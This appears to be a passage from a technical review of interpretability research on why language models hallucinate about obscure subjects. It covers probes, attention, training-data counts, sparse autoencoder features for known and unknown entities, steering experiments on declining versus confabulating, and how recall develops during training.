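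Wikipedia page views did much worse, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.32. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because page views are extremely skewed and an ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits. In a second test, the label was the share of claims in a model-written biography that Wikipedia supports. For Vicuna 13B, the correlation with this share was 0.37 for raw page views and 0.66 for KEEN. When Gottesman and Geva used a thresholded logarithm of the page views instead, the page-view correlation rose to 0.65. They report in a footnote that KEEN still did better in all the other settings.

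A probe trained only on the PopQA questions, which cover films and football clubs as well as people, had a correlation of about 0.6 with the accuracy of the biographies. The biographies are all about people, so the probe must pick up more than the difference between people and other kinds of subject.

Their most informative experiment changed what the model had learned about a subject. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and applied the probe they had already trained. Accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18. The name's tokens and the type of entity stayed the same, so they can't explain the increases. But fine-tuning also repeats the name many times, so the score may have risen because the name became more familiar. Fine-tuning on paragraphs that mention the subject but say nothing informative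 about it would have been a good control.

Fine-tuning also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, while their KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva picked 85 subjects with this mismatch. Average accuracy on them had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, but the score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They then patched the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. The facts were still in the representation, but the later layers no longer extracted them. A probe for thin representations cannot detect these extraction errors.

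A variant of KEEN uses vocabulary projections instead of the raw vectors, so each of its weights belongs to a token. Tokens that raised the predicted accuracy were mostly meaningful words, such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie". Those that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations or word fragments, such as "imi" and "ac". Tuomi found similar fragments for invented people, so thin representations would be expected to look like this. However, "Senator" and "Players" also indicate the kind of subject. Pythia 12B answered 60% of questions about the football club Charlton Athletic correctly, far above its average, and a probe could predict some of that advantage just by recognizing that the subject is a football club.

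### Attention to the name

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, measured how strongly the final position attends to the subject, a later step than enrichment. They tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2 on questions such as a basketball player's birth year, using 13,631 players. For every attention head in every layer, they recorded the largest attention weight on any token of the name. They then used logistic regression to predict from these weights whether the answer would be correct.

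The models attended more strongly to the player's name when they answered correctly. Attention to the name predicted errors slightly less well than the probability the model gave its answer, but better than the player's popularity. Combining attention with the answer's probability usually gave the best predictions. For the two smaller models, attention in about the first half of the layers was usually enough to predict errors. A separate regression on the same attention weights predicted the player's popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models.

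The players are all the same type of entity and the question is always worded the same way, so differences in entity type or wording cannot explain the result. But weak attention to a name does not prove that its representation is thin. An attention head calculates its weight on the name partly from the vector there. The weight may be low because the vector is thin, or because the vector contains the birth year in a form the head doesn't respond to. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found errors despite attention to the subject.

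They measured popularity by counting the links from a subject's Wikidata entry to pages on Wikipedia and similar sites. They expected this count to correlate strongly with the subject's frequency in the training text, but such proxies can be poor. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities occur in Wikidata's statements with how often they occur in Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models, and found a correlation of only 0.29. Counting statements is different from counting links, so this result does not refute the attention results, but it is a good reason to count occurrences in the training text itself where possible.

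### Counting the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about two trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for roughly 10,000 subjects and answers, and counted how often each subject and its answer occurred in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, they used counts of how often the two occurred in the same document.

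They compared these counts with how well a single linear formula could replace the model's own way of recalling a relation. For the instrument a musician plays, for example, the formula is

o ≈ W s + b

where s is the subject representation at a middle layer, and o is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W describes how a small change in s changes o, averaged over eight example subjects, and b is a constant vector. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The share of such edits that work is a measure of the formula's quality, which the researchers call causality.

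Across relations, causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times that subjects and their answers occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66). Causality was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

The lower correlation for subjects alone affects what counts as an obscure subject. A person's name can be common in the training text but rarely appear with a particular fact, such as their mother's name. The model may have much information about such a person and still lack this fact, so a generally rich representation can still be thin for one question.

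But each point in this comparison is a relation whose frequency is averaged over many subjects, so the result does not show that, within one relation, obscure subjects have worse representations than famous ones. When Merullo and colleagues tried to predict the counts for individual pairs, they did little better than guessing the average. They did better at predicting the frequency of the answer alone, with about 70% of estimates within a factor of ten, but these estimates could depend heavily on the subject. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

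A model can also recall a fact when the linear formula for its relation is poor. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although causality for this relation was only 44% and each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls many of these facts in a way that no single linear formula captures.

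### Errors that depend on the subject

KEEN and the attention probe sort answers only into right and wrong. Cheang and colleagues also divided the wrong answers into associated errors, in which the output depends strongly on the subject, and unassociated errors, in which it doesn't. They used questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth.

They divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows LLaMA's results for the least and most viewed groups.

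| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

This is the clearest link between obscurity and errors that depend little on the subject. The labels do not depend on page views, so the sorting method alone does not produce the pattern. Cheang and colleagues add that associated errors may be a large share of the errors users encounter, since people often ask about popular subjects. In their data, though, only 29% of errors are associated even in the most viewed group. Either the model often fails to use what it has stored about well-known people, or the strict threshold puts too many errors in the unassociated group.

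To find out why the subject representations were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, the researchers looked at the input x to the second matrix of an MLP, which writes the MLP's output. They calculated how much of x lies along the directions that this matrix amplifies most:

overlap = ‖xᵀVVᵀ‖² / ‖x‖²

The columns of V are those directions, and the overlap runs from 0 to 1. In both models, the overlap was lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones. The MLP tends to add less to the representation when the overlap is low, so the overlap is a closer measure of enrichment than the vector's length, but it doesn't show whether the MLP adds anything true. The researchers made the comparison at the layer where the lengths differed most, which is where they were most likely to find a difference in overlap.

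Corrupting the subject representations changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. The vectors at the final position also distinguished unassociated errors from the other two groups. In early layers, these vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 across all questions. By layer 25, this had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each vector now contained information about a different person. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, as expected if the vectors mainly reflected the wording of the question.

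Some of this agreement follows from the sorting method. An error counts as associated only if the output depends on attention to the subject, so strong attention to the subject is expected in these errors, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. Vector length and page views are better evidence because neither was used to sort the errors.

### Why a rich representation can give a wrong answer

Associated errors resemble correct answers because the model recalls something real about the subject and applies it to the wrong question. The association between Barack Obama and Chicago gives a wrong answer if the question asks where he was born, but the right one if it asks where he taught law. (Cheang and colleagues use "studied in" as their example of a correct use of this association, but Obama did not study in Chicago.)

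Suppose a model answers one question about Obama correctly and another incorrectly. If both questions begin with his name, the vector at "Obama" is the same in both, because the rest of the question comes later. No probe that uses only this vector can tell the right answer from the wrong one. It can estimate how much the model has stored about Obama, but the error depends on what the question asks and how later layers respond to it.

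The next table shows how well different detectors separated LLaMA's errors from its correct answers, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Detector based on | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject representation | 0.91 | 0.65 |
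| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Even detectors with access to the whole question did badly on associated errors. Scores fell to around 0.8 on a mixture of both kinds of error. A test for thin representations therefore works well for obscure subjects but badly for famous ones. Users are also less likely to suspect wrong answers about famous subjects.

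Cheang and colleagues then trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. When it was trained to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the new questions that had led to them.

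*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar weakness with questions about scientists. For questions where Llama-3.1-8B could state the relevant facts separately, six common detectors based on internal states or uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.73.

*HACK* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It reports that probes can detect errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, even when the errors come from a different kind of prompt than the one used to train the probes. The two results are compatible. *HACK* used prompts designed to cause such errors, and the prompts may leave a recognizable trace of their own. Cheang and colleagues used plain questions and did not require the model to know the right answer.

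### What else a probe could be using

The type of question can predict errors surprisingly well. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict which ParaRel questions Llama-3-8B would answer correctly from the question text alone. They trained a classifier on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on Llama's internal state. In ParaRel, which Yu and colleagues also used, Llama gets nearly all questions right in some domains and nearly all wrong in others, so a classifier can often predict whether an answer will be correct by recognizing the domain.

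Seo and colleagues then trained and tested on different domains. The text encoder's AUROC fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so Llama's internal state does contain information about its own knowledge, but far less than one would infer from an AUROC of 0.89. The comparison is still imperfect because sBERT may have learned which names are famous. It would then be predicting partly from the subject's obscurity, which the probe is supposed to detect.

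Cheang and colleagues asked only about people, which avoided differences between types of entity. But their prompts put the relation first, as in "The name of the father of", so the vector at the end of the person's name can also contain information about the question. If LLaMA is worse at dates of birth than at fathers' names, a probe on the subject representation could use this difference. KEEN avoids this problem because its prompt doesn't mention a relation.

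The number of tokens in a name could also affect Cheang and colleagues' results. They averaged the length of the vectors over all the tokens of a name, not just the last. When the tokenizer splits a name into more pieces, more of the vectors in this average come from incomplete names. The 5% difference could therefore partly reflect how rare names are split, even if the vectors at the last token were equally long.

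Popularity is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. For LLaMA's unassociated errors, page views alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.04 below the probe on the subject representation. For Mistral, page views scored higher than the probe in the paper's main results (0.84 against 0.81), but the probe scored clearly higher in the appendix (0.89 against 0.81). Popularity could give the model more facts about the subject, but it could also just make the name more familiar.

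Language models do seem to represent familiar strings of tokens differently from unfamiliar ones. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether Phi-2 could be made to write out a full name from the vector at its last token. This worked up to 93% of the time for three-token names in their normal context, but at most 19% of the time when random three-token sequences replaced the names. The surrounding text probably helps the model guess a real name, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a probe could learn to separate well-known names from obscure ones by how completely the last token's vector represents the string, without using any facts about the subject.

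### Invented names and newer models

Three studies from the summer of 2026 address some of these problems. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained probes at the last-subject position to distinguish real names from invented ones of the same kind. For the cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, the invented names sounded Australian. They tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and checked samples of the names against Pythia's training text. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name occurred at most twice.

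The probe reached AUROCs above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters, and it worked best in layers just before the middle. It worked to some extent even in the smallest models. A model with 70 million parameters can store few facts about Allan Peiper, so the probe may depend mainly on whether the model has seen the name. Another language model, Gemma, generated the invented names, and its style could also have helped the probe. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that some invented names occurred in the training text, which may have affected the results. They did not compare famous real names with obscure real ones.

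*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four models of the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It used 42 names of each kind in each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00). The number of tokens could not explain this, since token count alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.68 for the athletes and 0.50 for the writers. Famous and obscure real names were also easy to separate (0.96 to 1.00), so the result doesn't depend on some oddity of the invented names.

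The same study gives the best evidence that recognizing a subject is different from having facts about it. The signal was nearly perfect in the 1.5B model, but that model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its sampled answers. The 11B model did so for 19. A more lenient standard, which ignored harmless omissions, raised the counts to 6 and 33. Small models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Brzezinka also tried to separate correct answers about famous athletes from wrong ones, with inconsistent results. The highest AUROC was 0.93, for the 11B model, but in one case the probe did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

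A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), covers twelve models, including Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It uses 1,200 real Polish subjects, divided into ten equal groups by page views, and 240 invented names closely matched to the real ones in token count. Probes separated real from invented names in every model family. Among the real names, however, the probe's score rose with popularity only in the models with extra training on Polish. In those models, the score's rank correlation with page views was 0.28 to 0.57, compared with at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

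Brzezinka also tested two of the Polish models as they were before their Polish training. With that training, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a 12B model based on Mistral-NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in an 8B model based on Llama 3.1. The names, tokenizer and architecture stayed the same, so the extra training must have caused the change. Like KEEN's fine-tuning test, this rules out explanations based on how a name is spelled or split into tokens. It doesn't show that the probe depends on facts, because training on Polish text also makes a model more familiar with Polish names in general.

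The score also helped predict wrong answers after Brzezinka controlled for page views and subject category (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B). This is about as direct a test of the popularity explanation as any in these studies, although Brzezinka describes the same question as open elsewhere in the paper.

Both of Brzezinka's studies mainly used the vector at the end of the prompt, so a weak signal could mean either that the subject representation is thin or that the attention heads failed to read from it. An empty reading in Tuomi's study is ambiguous in the same way. Srinivas and colleagues used the right position but compared only real names with invented ones. None of the three studies shows how much the subject representation of an obscure real person contains beyond a sign that the name is familiar.

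Qwen3-14B's internal state distinguished real Polish names from invented ones, but this was a poor indication that the model could answer questions about the real ones. Even for the most popular tenth of the subjects, only 16% of its answers were correct, and its wrong answers were confident.

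## Why a model answers when it does not know the subject

Weak enrichment explains why the correct answer is missing from a model's internal state, but not why the model then outputs a wrong city or sport instead of "I don't know."

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it rarely declines to answer. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" nearly always continues with a sport, whoever Batkin is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this opening to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball". When the researchers instead asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and declined to name one.

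After pretraining, developers teach chat models to decline questions they cannot answer. Google reported that training on examples of declining made Gemma 2 more factual, and Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly. When a chat model still gives a wrong answer about a subject it does not know, an explanation of the error must therefore include why this training did not take effect.

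### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A vector inside a language model mixes many pieces of information, and its individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼ(x) · dⱼ

Here x is the vector, b is a constant, dⱼ is a direction and aⱼ(x) is its activation, which is zero for most directions. Each direction with its activation is called a feature (or latent). Training minimizes

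‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ · (number of active features)

where SAE(x) is the sum above and λ sets the penalty for using more features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of dⱼ to x and checking how the output changes.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a subject. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded everything in between. They then recorded which features were active at the last-subject position and scored each one:

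score = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

The score for features that mark unknown subjects reverses the two terms. In the 2B model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

To find features that work for all kinds of subject, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. The known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". These features are much more general than the entity cells Yona and colleagues found, each of which is meant to respond to one entity.

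Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost every question about unknown subjects, and it also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced declining only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. The model normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, was born, but with this steering it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

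The autoencoders were built from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. The distinction between known and unknown subjects therefore exists before chat training, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training uses it.

Two attention heads that extract attributes in later layers (18 and 20) normally attend more to the names of known subjects. Steering with the unknown-entity feature also reduced this attention, even when the subject was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. If the features have the same effect without steering, failing to recognize a name could cause an extraction error even when the subject representation contains the answer.

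The way the researchers sorted subjects leaves open whether the features detect a familiar name or stored facts about it. The study discarded well-known names about which the model could state only one fact, and those cases would have helped distinguish the two. It also counted a familiar name as unknown if the model got everything about it wrong.

A chat model may have some internal sign of uncertainty even when it answers. Ferrando and colleagues took the questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had answered and looked for features that distinguished its correct answers from its errors just before it began to answer. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation.

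### A default towards declining

Lindsey and colleagues studied how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a 30-million-feature replacement for the model's MLPs and estimated how much each feature contributed, on a given prompt, to other features and to the output. They then tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

In their account, Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. "Unknown name" features, which seem to respond to any name unless something suppresses them, add to the effect. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

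Nothing comparable happens for Michael Batkin, but the question still activates features related to sports, which push the model to name a sport. The model apologizes instead because its tendency to do so is stronger, though the push to name a sport remains. When the researchers activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes led to answers such as "Hypothetical".

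Activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline, which does not fit the proposed mechanism. The interventions that did work had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those prompts.

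If this account is right, a model like Haiku should be fairly safe from error when its representation of a subject carries no information about it, because nothing would suppress the model's default of declining to answer. The risk is greater when the model has enough information to recognize a subject but not enough to answer the question.

### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues propose that this is what happened when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked it the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it declined to answer.

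Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough on the Karpathy question, the model declined to answer. They conclude that Haiku answered because it recognized the name, even though it did not know a paper to give.

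The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. The researchers do not report whether Haiku could name any of Karpathy's papers when asked in another way. Karpathy co-wrote a different well-known paper with "ImageNet" in its title, so the model may have had a correct answer available and selected the wrong one, which would be an extraction error.

The proposed mechanism gives four cases. The table shows the behaviour it predicts, assuming that the chat model has learned to decline by default.

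| Name | Representation | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Rich | Usually answers correctly | Usually answers correctly |
| Familiar | Thin | Guesses | Guesses |
| Unfamiliar | Thin | Guesses | Declines |
| Unfamiliar | Rich | Usually answers correctly | Declines needlessly |

The evidence is most direct for familiar names with rich representations, such as Michael Jordan, and for unfamiliar names with thin ones, such as Batkin and Wilson Brown. In both cases, researchers observed the behaviour and could change it by altering the model's features. Cheang and colleagues' results from training LLaMA to refuse questions are also consistent with this explanation, because the training carried over to new questions mainly where the model's errors had depended little on the subject.

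Karpathy is the only familiar name with a thin representation for which researchers have traced the suppression of declining, and it may not be a clean example. The smallest Bielik model shows that familiar names can have thin representations, because it rarely described famous Polish athletes correctly even though a probe could tell their names from invented ones. But Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged answer in 2,520 sampled answers about athletes. Because the Bielik models hardly ever decline, their results cannot show that a familiar name stops a model from declining.

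There is no clear natural example of a name that is unfamiliar to a model but has a rich representation. Steering Gemma 2 to decline a question about LeBron James imitates such a case. Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, declined to describe 24% of famous Polish athletes, and its internal state suggested that these athletes were less familiar to it than the rest. But Brzezinka did not show that the model could have described them correctly.

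In all four cases, "rich" and "thin" are inferences from the model's answers. None of these studies measured both the attributes in the subject representation and the recognition features on the same questions.

### Do models use these features?

Strong steering shows that a model can react to a feature, but not that the feature's normal activation determines whether the model declines to answer. Che and Li (2026) tested this in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* with the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

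The original findings held up. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline 79% of 400 questions about unknown subjects, up from 33%. This steering adds a vector about twice as long as the one already there, which pushes the feature far beyond its normal range.

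Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to a high but normal value at the last token of the name. On 400 new questions, the model declined to answer only 1.5 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature at that token to the extreme value reached by the published steering raised the rate by 12 points. The published steering also changes the tokens after the name, so much of its 46-point effect may come from those tokens and have little to do with the subject representation.

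They also paired questions about known subjects with matching questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined to answer the questions about unknown subjects 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from each unknown subject to its known match reproduced only 12% of this difference, and doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

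Familiarity may still matter, because a model can represent it across many features. Che and Li repeated the test with the direction from the average vector for known subjects to the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying an unknown subject's position along this direction to a known subject reproduced 89% of the difference in declining. Copying a known subject's position to an unknown subject removed only 7%. So the direction is nearly enough to make Llama decline, but the model will still decline without it. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, with 27% reproduced and 61% removed.

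Another of their experiments separates recognition from stored facts more directly. They asked Gemma about the same subject under a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. Over 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name, and the known-entity feature was also higher. Copying only this feature's value into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole vector at the end of the name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full difference.

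The facts therefore reached later layers through the rest of the vector, and making a name look more familiar did not supply them. This is also good evidence that a poor subject representation causes some natural errors. However, the evidence covers only subjects for which the model has facts under another name, and copying the whole vector also replaces whatever identifies the subject.

Other follow-ups agree that models represent the distinction but disagree about how useful it is for control. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B. Its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.89 for an ordinary probe, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to Che and Li's summary, steering this feature did not improve the model's calibration, and removing several features made the model invent more.

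Brzezinka had more success with Gemma-4-12B, using the difference between the average vectors for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing layer 30 towards "unfamiliar" raised how often the model declined to answer about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure or invented ones from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies. Random vectors of the same length produced no refusals and garbled the text.

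The largest of these pushes was about 0.4 times the length of the model's own vector, much weaker than the steering in Gemma 2. But Brzezinka applied it at every position while the model wrote its answer, so the result doesn't show that the representation of the name normally controls whether the model declines to answer. Brzezinka also used the same 42 athletes per group to find the direction and to test it.

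Steering a model to decline more questions may strengthen a general tendency to decline without making the subject seem unfamiliar. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differed only in whether the subject was real, such as "Pride and Prejudice" and an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie". They computed the average difference in activations between the two kinds of question. Adding this difference to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Directions obtained from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests had some of the same effects.

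### Models that answer by default

Not all chat models share Haiku's default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small chat models 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in their training data. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and declined none. For instance, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor.

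Qwen declined to answer 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all such questions named a year, and the refusals usually began by mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff. The date seems to have triggered the refusals, and an obscure subject alone did not. Kazei also searched 32,768 autoencoder features and found a clear marker of upcoming refusals but none of upcoming wrong answers. This suggests that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a special signal to decline. The missing marker is weak evidence by itself because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the vectors.

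Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei therefore groups Llama with Haiku and Gemma 2 as models that decline by default, and suggests that post-training sets the default. That is plausible, but a model that answers by default and reacts strongly to recent dates would also decline these questions at a high rate, so the rate alone does not show which circuit is responsible.

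Kazei's steering experiments show that declining has little to do with the facts themselves. On 30 questions that Qwen had declined, steering it away from declining produced 23 wrong answers and two correct ones. This was expected, because the questions were about events after its training, but it confirms that suppressing a refusal doesn't supply a fact. When Qwen was steered towards declining on questions it had answered wrongly, nearly all its responses began like a refusal, but only about 30% ended as one because the model usually went on to give an answer.

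Whether a model declines to answer can depend as much on the type of subject as on whether the subject is familiar. In Brzezinka's larger test, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, another Polish model, each gave 1,600 sampled answers without declining once. Gemma-4-12B declined 44% of the time for real subjects and 62% of the time for invented ones. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a learned caution about biographies. Gemma therefore probably guessed about some obscure villages when it would often have declined to answer about an equally obscure writer.

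## How enrichment is learned during training

Studying trained models, like those discussed so far, can show which subjects a model represents poorly, but not how this came about. In an untrained model, the early layers add no useful information to the representation of any name. During training, the MLPs must learn the facts and the attention heads must learn to retrieve them.

### One model at 32 points in training

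EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, saved at different points in training. In the March version of their paper, Yu and colleagues used every fifth checkpoint of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, plus the last, for a total of 32. They collected 8,345 questions that the final checkpoint got wrong and used patching to sort them into early-site and late-site errors. Then, at each of the 32 checkpoints, they projected the outputs of the lower 12 MLPs and the upper 12 attention layers onto the vocabulary to measure how strongly those outputs favored the correct answer.

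On questions that the final model answered correctly, the lower MLPs gradually learned to promote the answer over roughly the first half of training. They followed a very similar curve on questions with late-site errors, which correspond to extraction errors. On questions with early-site errors, which correspond to enrichment errors, they learned to lower the correct answer's score. The upper attention layers learned to promote the correct answer only on questions that the final model got right, and only after the lower MLPs stopped improving, around checkpoint 70.

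Yu and colleagues conclude that the two steps of recall develop one after the other and that a failure of either causes errors. They take the negative MLP scores as a sign that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. However, an MLP with nothing stored about Asprey should affect London's score about as much as any other city's. A negative score could mean that the MLPs promoted a wrong city, or that they lowered the scores of all cities alike. Scores for other possible answers would have helped tell these apart, but the researchers do not report any.

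Because the final checkpoint determined the groups, the curves also can't show whether a question moved between groups during training. If the model recalled a fact halfway through training and later lost it, the question would count as an enrichment error from the start. The similarity between late-site errors and correct answers is more informative, because the sorting method did not require their MLP curves to rise together. However, the experiment used only one small model and does not appear in the main text of the paper's published version.

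### The same facts in different words

Nobody knows exactly what a model read about Asprey, or in how many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A biography has one sentence for each attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates.

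Researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on biographies of a group of people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model how to answer questions, but the model could have learned the answers to the test questions only from the biographies.

When trained on a single biography per person, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 exposures to each person. Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and kept the training settings the same.

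| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in the usual order | 41% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To find out where the model stored the facts, they trained linear probes on its final layer at the positions just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word right before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding text, such as a particular birth date and university, rather than to the person. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probes predicted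 all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models a name without the biography. In this test, a probe's accuracy at predicting the person's attributes closely tracked the model's accuracy at answering questions after fine-tuning.

This is the best controlled evidence that, depending on the training text, a model may fail to link a name to its facts. The names and facts were the same in every condition, so the number of tokens in a name and the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the results. Repetition alone was not enough to create the link. But the probes used the final layer, and in the name-only test they used a token after the name. They therefore show that the facts can be recovered from the name alone, but not that early MLPs add them at the last-subject position.

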